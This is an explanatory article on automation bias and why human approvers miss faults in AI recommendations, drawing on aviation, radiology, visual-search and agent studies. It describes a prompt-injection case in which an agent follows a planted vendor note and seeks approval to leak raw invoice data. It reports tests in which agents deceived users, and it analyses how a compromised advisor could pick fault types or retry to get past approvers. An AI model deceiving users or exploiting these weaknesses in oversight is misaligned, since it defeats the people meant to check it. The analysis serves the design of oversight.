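# Automation bias and human approval of compromised AI recommendations

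## What human approval is meant to catch

Human approval is a safeguard for AI systems that act or advise people who act. The system proposes something, such as a diagnosis, a payment or a code change, and a person must accept it before it takes effect. This arrangement is usually called a "human in the loop", and it is older than present-day AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the human was there to prevent harm, and to autonomous weapons, where the human had to authorise the consequential step. With AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out many steps on their own), both jobs fall to the ordinary user, who is also trying to get work done.

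Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a case that shows the difficulty. A user asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". While doing this, the agent reads a vendor note in which someone has planted instructions. It follows them, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. Nothing on the prompt looks wrong, since the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. If the user approves, the agent sends the auditor the raw data that the user had said not to share.

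The user is the *approver*, the person who must accept or reject a recommendation or proposed action before it takes effect. The agent is the *advisor*, a term that also covers systems that only make suggestions, such as a program that suggests a reading of an X-ray to a doctor. Once the agent acts on the planted note, it is a *compromised advisor*: its recommendations serve an aim other than the approver's. An agent that attached the wrong file by mistake might do as much damage, but nobody would have chosen that outcome. The request itself is a case of *subtle corruption*, a fault that looks like routine good work. If the agent had asked to send the rows to a stranger, anyone who read the prompt could have spotted the problem from the address. With report.csv, the approver has to open the file, remember the original restriction and compare the two. The time and effort this takes is the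 *verification cost*, and people use agents largely to avoid such effort.

An AI advisor can be compromised in several ways. An outsider may hide instructions in content that the system reads, such as a web page, an email or a vendor's note. Somebody may tamper with a model's training data so that faults appear later in otherwise sound work. Training may also leave a system with aims that diverge from its user's, even without an attacker. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) reports misbehaviour without an attacker in tests of 11 widely used agents, which were given simple reading, writing and searching tasks in deliberately disturbed environments. All the agents showed deception of the user, although the users' instructions were benign. Whether this deception reflects an "aim" is debatable, but it can mislead an approver who relies on the agent's own account.

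### The vocabulary of misplaced trust

Researchers had names for the approver's mistakes long before there were language models. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, reproduces a definition by Mosier and colleagues that describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A driver who knows the town shows automation bias by following a navigation device's instruction to turn left, past a sign that points right.

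The bias produces two sorts of error. A *commission error* is doing something wrong because the system advised it, as when the same driver follows the device into a closed road. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker did not mark the word. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, gives a more serious example, in which a novice delays reporting a patient's slow deterioration because the monitoring system has raised no alert. The invoice case has elements of both errors. The approver does the wrong thing on the agent's suggestion, partly because nothing on the screen flagged the contents of the file.

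According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions of *complacency* vary but generally agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than they should, and performance fails as a result. A driver who hardly looks over their shoulder after some months with a blind-spot warning light meets the first two conditions, and meets the third when the light fails. For judging a safeguard, it makes sense to drop the third condition, because an attacker can exploit the habit well before an accident reveals it. Complacency then means checking a system less than its failures warrant, usually after it has been reliable. It overlaps a good deal with automation bias, and psychologists explain both largely by where people put their attention.

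*Over-reliance* and *under-reliance* describe how a decision turned out. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. The nursing article describes how under-reliance becomes a habit on a hospital ward. A nurse gets a third sepsis alert in one night for patients who seem stable on examination. After weeks of false alarms, the nurse dismisses alerts by reflex and will dismiss a true one the same way.

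Over-reliance does not by itself prove automation bias. An approver can read all the available information, think hard, and still accept a bad recommendation because the fault was too well hidden. It would be a mistake to blame that approver for inattention or to prescribe more vigilance.

### Why the approval rate says so little

Suppose that a company's records show its staff approving 99% of what an AI system proposes. This looks like rubber-stamping, and it may be. It may also be exactly what good review looks like, if 99% of the proposals are sound. Judging between the two takes three other quantities. The *base rate of faults* is the share of all recommendations that are faulty. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty recommendations that the approver rejects or corrects, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of sound ones that the approver rejects. If these are b, c and f, then

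approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − c).

When b is small, the second term has little effect on the approval rate. Raising the catch rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only b, which is one percentage point when the base rate is 1%. The table gives the figures for 1,000 recommendations, ten of which are faulty.

| What the approver does | Approval rate | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
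|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects ten at random | 99% | 1% on average | 1% on average |
| Rejects exactly the ten faulty ones | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A careful approver and one who rejects at random can have the same approval rate. Writers on oversight sometimes overlook this. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), discusses a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the score, and the EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but officers would also have agreed frequently if the scores were mostly right. To tell the difference, one would have to know how often officers followed scores that were wrong.

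The false rejection rate needs to be reported beside the catch rate because, as the last row of the table shows, a reviewer who refuses everything catches every fault but makes the system useless. Hossain and colleagues guard against this by reporting approvals of both unsafe and legitimate requests. With a conventional prompt, which briefly described the pending action, their volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones, giving a catch rate of 45.0% and a false rejection rate of 8.3%.

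Half the requests in that experiment were malicious, a share no real office would see. If the same two rates held in a workplace where one request in a hundred was faulty, then out of 10,000 requests the approvers would stop 45 of the 100 bad ones and about 820 good ones. Only about one refusal in twenty would be right. The rates probably would not hold, though, since people whose refusals are nearly always needless are likely to refuse less. Hossain and colleagues expect *habituation*, the weakening of attention to a repeated prompt, to become the main danger where violations are rare.

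### How much rests on the click

Hossain and colleagues describe human approval as the most common safeguard for agents and the main point at which human judgement enters the agents' work. Mitchell and colleagues object that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, whom companies tell to review and double-check but give almost no means of doing so. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some users gave up on reviewing and switched to automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

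European law also relies on human judgement. Apart from outright bans, the strictest rules in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act's provision on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

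Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find the Act's reference to automation bias odd because it is the only psychological bias the Act mentions and, to their knowledge, the first mentioned explicitly in any EU law. The legislative history does not explain the choice. They also think Article 14 places the duty badly. It makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, while workload, training and much else that contributes to it lie with the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. They reject the reading that a notice in the manual would be enough, since the article requires oversight to be effective. But they concede that enforcement would be hard, because one bad decision does not establish a bias, and for many decisions nobody can be certain what the unbiased answer would have been.

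Their concern about the opposite error, needless refusal, matters just as much for anyone designing an approval step. A provider anxious to comply could build a system that nudges overseers towards refusal. The needless refusals would then harm the deployer and the people whose cases the system handles.

Another gap concerns compromised advisors in particular. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", but the request to send report.csv did not appear to be any of these. An agent that reconciles invoices would probably not count as high-risk in the first place, because the category covers certain regulated products and a list of sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings.

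Article 14 does not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the listed sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety law. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards telling providers what compliance involves. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then. The details of what Article 14 will require are therefore still open,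 and evidence about which forms of oversight work could influence them.

The broadest assessment of automation bias with current AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, some of them nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that people in some contexts rely too much on AI outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Bengio and colleagues add that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result.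 These findings don't give a general rate at which people catch AI errors, or show that approvers accept every recommendation.

Most experiments on automation bias use errors that a system happened to make or that an experimenter scattered among the cases. The catch rate from such an experiment is an average over the places where errors fell. For example, an approver might stop 90% of faulty payments but only 10% of faulty file transfers. If faults are split equally between the two, the catch rate is 50%. If an attacker puts faults only in file transfers, the catch rate is 10%, even though the approver is just as careful. Direct evidence on this is recent. As late as February 2026, *Are You Sure?* (2026) described people's susceptibility to deception by a compromised agent as unexplored. The older experiments, in cockpits and clinics, are far more numerous, but it is unclear how much lower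 their catch rates would have been if someone had chosen the errors to get past the approver.

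## How a reviewer decides whether to check

Checking a recommendation costs time on every occasion, but it pays only when the recommendation is faulty and the check finds the fault. An approver who wants to keep total costs low should therefore check when

p × s × L > c.

Here p is the approver's estimate of the base rate of faults, s is the chance that a check finds a fault that is there, and L is the loss if the fault goes through. The verification cost is c, which stood for the catch rate in the approval-rate formula. The left-hand side is the average loss that one check prevents.

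Suppose a clerk approves payments proposed by an AI system and believes that one in 1,000 is wrong. A wrong payment loses the company $10,000. A check costs $10 of the clerk's time and finds 80% of wrong payments, so it prevents an average loss of 1/1,000 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $8. Approving the payment unread is therefore $2 cheaper. If a wrong payment loses $50,000, the same check prevents an average loss of $40, and the clerk should check every payment. Checking breaks even when p, the believed probability that a payment is wrong, equals c/(s × L), where c is the cost of a check, s is the share of wrong payments it finds, and L is the loss from a wrong payment. The break-even probability is one in 800 for the smaller loss and one in 4,000 for the larger.

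By this calculation, a clerk who approves the $10,000 payments without reading them is behaving sensibly, even though the catch rate is zero. But the clerk spends the time on checking, while the company bears the loss. If the clerk gives a $50,000 loss only a tenth of the weight that the company does, a check seems to the clerk to be worth $4, and the clerk will skip checks that the company would want.

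The inequality covers only whether to check, but reviewers also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this by assuming that the chance of missing a fault shrinks exponentially with the time spent looking. In Lijo's example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and letting it through takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. It is about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10%, four minutes at 2%, and less than one minute at 1%.

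The corresponding catch rates are 92%, 58% and 15%. In each case about 0.85% of the work goes out with a fault, because the worker checks less as the AI system improves, by just enough to cancel the improvement. The exact cancellation depends on the exponential assumption, but Lijo proves that a lower believed error rate never leads to more checking, however detection depends on checking time. These are predictions about a worker who minimises costs, and real people may not. Lijo cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes.

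### Discrimination and the criterion

An approver who does look at a recommendation must still decide how suspicious it has to seem before rejecting it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, describes this decision. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to monitoring AI systems.

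The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the approver an impression of how wrong it looks, which can be placed on a scale. Faulty recommendations look worse on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. A sound payment may look odd because the supplier is new, and a fraudulent one may look routine. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions in each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same spread. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the approver can tell faulty recommendations from sound ones. The *criterion* is the point on the scale above which the approver rejects a recommendation.

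The catch rate is the part of the faulty curve that lies above the criterion, and the false rejection rate is the part of the sound curve that lies above it. Lowering the criterion raises both rates, and raising it lowers both. To catch more faults without also refusing more sound work, the approver needs a larger d′, which might come from better information or more skill. Researchers can work out d′ from the two rates, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains:

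d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A catch rate of 84% and a false rejection rate of 16% give 1 − (−1) = 2.

The best place for the criterion depends on the base rate. Take d′ = 2, put the average sound recommendation at 0 and the average faulty one at 2, and suppose that a missed fault and a needless rejection cost the same. An impression of strength x is then e^(2x − 2) times as likely to come from a faulty recommendation as from a sound one. Before looking, the odds of a fault are p/(1 − p). The approver should reject when the product of these two numbers is greater than 1, which puts the criterion at

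x = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p).

| Base rate of faults | Best criterion | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 4.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |

The approver is equally good at telling faulty recommendations from sound ones in every row. At a base rate of 1%, moderately suspicious recommendations are nearly all sound, so it makes sense to let them through. Out of 10,000 recommendations, this approver stops about 10 of the 100 faulty ones and refuses about five sound ones, making 95 mistakes in total. If the criterion stayed at 1.00, the approver would stop 84 faulty ones but also refuse about 1,570 sound ones. Approving everything would produce 100 mistakes, hardly more than the fewest this approver can make.

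A missed fault usually does more harm than a needless refusal, so weighting the two equally is unrealistic for many safeguards. If a missed fault does ten times as much harm, the best catch rate at a 1% base rate rises from 10% to 44%. If it does 99 times as much, the criterion returns to 1.00 and the catch rate to 84%. An organisation that wants approvers to catch rare faults therefore has to accept many needless refusals, and its staff have to believe that it will.

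The volunteers who reviewed agents' requests for Hossain and colleagues leaned towards approval, even though half the requests were malicious. They caught 45.0% of the unsafe requests and wrongly rejected 8.3% of the legitimate ones. By the same arithmetic, these rates imply a d′ of about 1.3 if we treat the volunteers as a single reviewer. With that d′ and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 74% of the unsafe requests and rejected about 26% of the legitimate ones.

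### What people do when targets are rare

The best evidence that people move their criterion in this way comes from visual search, where they look for a target such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images somewhat like those at airport security. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that later studies found it with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

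*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "no target" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but its size may be overstated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

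The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, feedback that mostly confirmed there was nothing to find. Most approvers get no such feedback, so these laboratory results may overstate the shift in them. The effect reversed in some tasks where people categorized items one at a time without feedback. As targets became rarer, people became more willing to count borderline items as targets. Caruso and colleagues report that this reversal doesn't reliably appear in visual search. Approving AI recommendations has something in common with both kinds of task, so approvers may not all become more lenient as faults become rarer.

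Fleck and Mitroff replicated the low-prevalence effect, then removed most of it by letting people correct their answers. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothing, birds and food. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when one in ten did, and 31% when one in fifty did. Their false alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as tools became rarer. The averages imply a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels, which is consistent with a change in criterion alone. Participants who could correct themselves missed only 4%, 10% and 10% at the same levels.

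Fleck and Mitroff conclude that many misses were slips of the hand. People had grown so used to pressing the "no target" key that they pressed it before reacting to a tool they had seen. An approver who clicks through dozens of prompts could easily make a similar slip, and a few seconds to undo an approval might help. Slips are a less plausible explanation when a person spends longer on each case. Fleck and Mitroff doubt that their result explains errors in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

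Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested in a working clinic whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers.

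Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, because no one could raise the share of cancers in a real clinic to 50% without the staff noticing. The results also do not fit a pure change of criterion neatly. False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The hit and false alarm rates imply a d′ of roughly 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. With so few cancers, that difference could also be due to chance, but the clinic may also have made discrimination harder. Earlier laboratory work by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence made no difference to radiologists' overall ability to tell diseased cases from healthy ones.

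Some of the misses probably come from ending the search too soon. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that target prevalence affects both how people judge each item and how long they look before giving up. Giving up early resembles the shortened check in Lijo's model. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays and attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention instead. If they are right, telling approvers how serious a missed fault would be may do little, because people don't weigh the consequences while their minds are wandering.

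The most troubling figures for anyone worried about an attacker come from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for 78 kinds of forbidden item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. People playing a game have little at stake, so the percentages may not carry over to real security work. But the players often saw forbidden items of some kind and still missed most of the rarest ones. An approver who regularly catches wrong amounts and misspelled names may likewise be poorly prepared for a kind of fault that has never come up before.

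### When the advisor tries again

A compromised advisor may have many chances to get a faulty proposal approved. Suppose the approver has a 90% chance of catching each faulty proposal, independently of the others, and the advisor can make another after a refusal. If the advisor makes ten, the chance that the approver catches them all is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 65%.

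If the operator instead switches the system off at the first catch, the chance that at least one faulty proposal passes is 10%, however many the advisor would have made, because the first one either passes or ends the deployment. This assumes that the approver recognises a caught fault as a sign of compromise and that somebody acts on it at once. A faulty payment often looks like an ordinary mistake, which the approver corrects before carrying on. If half of the catches led to a shutdown, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passed would be 18%, and if one catch in ten did, it would be 46%.

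An operator also can't shut the system down after every refusal, because when faults are rare, most refusals may be unnecessary. The 10% figure is therefore realistic only where somebody can quickly tell an attack from a mistake or a false alarm.

The assumption of independence is partly right. In *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) asked people to find a letter T among Ls, and showed them the same displays twice at separate points in a long session. In one condition, people missed 41% of the targets the first time and 36% the second time. If the errors were independent, people would have missed about 15% of the targets both times, but they missed 20%. Wolfe and colleagues estimate that 70% to 90% of the errors, depending on the condition, were random and the rest were related to the particular display.

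Targets that are hard to see produce more repeated errors. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, showed people displays containing two Ts, each display twice. When both Ts stood out clearly, people missed a T on both showings of 4.8% of the displays, about what chance predicts. When one T was faint, this rose to 17.8%, and the excess came from people missing the same T again. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, reanalysed several experiments and found that one error also made another more likely soon afterwards, especially in tasks without feedback. If an approver has just accepted a compromised recommendation, a second one sent soon afterwards might therefore reach them while they are still inattentive.

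This dependence can help the approver or the attacker. An approver might always catch nine kinds of fault and never catch a tenth, for an average catch rate of 90% across the ten kinds. If an advisor picks one kind at random and repeats it ten times, the chance that any fault passes is 10%, compared with 65% for ten independent attempts at the same average catch rate. If the advisor tries each kind once, a fault is certain to pass unless an earlier catch ends the deployment. An attacker who already knows which kind the approver misses needs only one attempt.

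### Where the approver's estimate comes from

The p in the checking inequality is a belief that approvers form mainly from past experience with the advisor. That experience is less informative than it seems, because a fault that nobody looks for may go unnoticed for a long time. The clerk who stops checking payments, for example, no longer collects the evidence that would show when to start again. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who learn the truth about an AI system only when they verify its answers, while unverified use gives them a noisier and more optimistic impression. This is an assumption of the simulation rather than a finding about people, but it is a reasonable one.

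Lijo calculates how much evidence it takes to justify not checking. If k thorough audits in a row find no faults, the error rate is below about 3/k with 95% confidence. To show that wrong payments are rarer than one in 800, the break-even point for a $10,000 loss, the clerk would need about 2,400 clean audits in a row. Few approvers have done anywhere near that many when they start approving recommendations without reading them.

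Underestimating p can lose more time than it saves, and the savings are easier to see than the losses. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value can save about 12 minutes per task but cause an overall loss of 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra faults. Overestimating the rate tenfold wastes only about seven minutes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which workers who overrate the AI system delegate too much to it and do worse work. Lijo also tested the prediction on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures each. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting system's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.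 The experiment used a single AI model with explicit costs, so it is not evidence about people.

Even 2,400 clean audits would not be enough with a compromised advisor, because they support a low p only if the next recommendation comes from the same process as the audited ones. The agent that reconciled invoices could have had a perfect record until it read the vendor's note. From then on its requests served someone else's aim, but the approver had not seen the note and so had no reason to revise p. A model whose corrupted training shows only in rare circumstances could likewise have a perfect record until those circumstances arise.

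Suppose the true chance of a fault in the payment now on the clerk's screen is one in ten instead of one in 1,000. A $10 check would then prevent an average loss of $800, but the clerk, who still relies on the old record, would skip it. The values of s and L also come from ordinary mistakes, and an attacker can choose a fault that is more damaging and harder to find. If the clerk's usual check would find this fault only once in 100 times, it would prevent an average loss of $10, which is what the check costs, so even a clerk who knew the true odds would gain nothing on average by checking.

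## Monitoring automation that is usually right

A pilot watching an autopilot that has worked well for years faces much the same problem as the clerk with a long record of sound payments. Psychologists studied pilots first, and much of what they know about how people stop paying attention to a reliable system comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms. Monitoring differs a little from approval because a monitor has to notice a problem without a prompt, while an approver receives a request to answer.

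In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, and then ask a person to watch the machine for failures. Research on vigilance had already found that even highly motivated people become less effective after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more information, even an attentive person can't follow each decision closely enough to check it, and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable. A user who approves sending report.csv because the recipient and the file name look right is making this kind of judgement.

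Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant detection rate were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than people with a variable one. Because the constant rate was low for some of them, a good record can't be the whole explanation. People may become complacent about any system that behaves predictably.

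Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This suggests that their attention had gone to steering and fuel when they also had those tasks, and had not simply faded as it does in Bainbridge's example of the uneventful display. But a later review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people with only one task, such as interpreting heart traces with a computer's help.

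### Better on average, worse when the aid fails

Everyone in that experiment had automation, so the results could not show how well they would have done without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without automation in a study published in 1999, and Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also watched a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

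These students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, or 41%. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one student with the aid followed none, and 23% followed all six. The group with the aid still did better overall, because the aid was right about the other 88 events. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

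| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 (no wrong instruction to follow) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on events where it was right and about six fewer where it failed. If these rates held, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five. The rates would probably change, since people might check a worse aid more often. Still, an organisation can see a real improvement from an AI system even when its staff catch few of the system's faults.

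Professional pilots made the same kinds of error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire during simulated flights. During preparation, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine in response to the false message.

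In a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots agreed that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers weaken the case that shutting it down was a reasonable precaution, even though a fire can destroy an aircraft that would fly safely with one engine off.

In an experiment that Mosier and colleagues published in 1992, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*).

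### How checking declines

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) describes how people gradually give less attention to a reliable automated system. People with several tasks give the system part of their attention. While it works, checking it turns up nothing, so they check less and attend to other tasks. If a fault occurs while they are not looking, they may never learn of it, so they become more confident and check even less. If they do notice a fault, their trust falls and they start checking again.

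In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested this account with 88 engineering students who supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair, which it carried out if the student confirmed. Students could check the diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows. Some students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Among those who worked through a long session, this early failure sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. These students still opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% among students whose aid had a perfect record. The early failure also made students less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis at the end (4.5% against 20.4%).

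The evidence for a downward spiral was weaker. The share of necessary readings that students opened did not fall significantly over the session, and students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than students who had seen five. In another experiment with the same simulation, students opened fewer readings over time, but the ones they dropped were useful but not necessary, and they still opened over 90% of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues caution that such habits usually take months or years to develop, while their experiments lasted hours.

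Experience does not seem to prevent complacency or automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice could not overcome complacency. They also found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. In the 1998 cockpit study, the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. Neither eliminates it, but training can reduce some of the errors it causes. In another of Skitka's experiments, people who were taught about automation bias made fewer commission errors, but not fewer omission errors. Telling people that they must verify the aid's directions made no significant difference.

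### Looking without taking in

Some people check everything they should and still accept a wrong recommendation. Manzey and colleagues found this in the other life-support experiment, in which 42 students had an automated aid and 14 did not. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, although all had heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

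The software recorded which readings students opened and how long they spent on them. Seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed to verify the diagnosis. The other 11 had opened every one, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had spent about as long as they did when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that students who missed the error had checked the readings without paying attention to them.

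They tested this idea in the experiment with 88 students by stopping the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis and asking what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, six of them without a complete check. Another four had opened all the necessary readings but could not report them correctly, and three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they needed.

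The numbers are small, but the same pattern appeared in both experiments. It matters to any organisation that uses activity logs to judge its approvers. In the invoice case, a log might show that the user opened report.csv and spent ten seconds on it, but not whether they noticed the raw invoice rows or remembered asking for totals only.

### When the system does more of the work

A system can gather information, interpret it, recommend an action or carry the action out. Researchers call the share of this work that the system does the *degree of automation*. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments on its effects. With more automation, people performed better and tended to have a lighter workload while the system worked, but they performed worse when it failed. They were also less aware of the situation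 in general. The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from interpreting information to helping select an action. An AI agent that proposes an action and waits for approval already helps select the action.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found this kind of difference among pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. One aid only showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, while another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something did not fit. The aid that recommended actions did more harm than the other.

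The results of Manzey and colleagues were less clear. In the experiment with 56 students, those with an aid had one of three versions. The first only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third also carried them out once the student confirmed. In these groups, 43%, 50% and 36% of the students, respectively, accepted the wrong diagnosis. The differences were not significant, but with only 14 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

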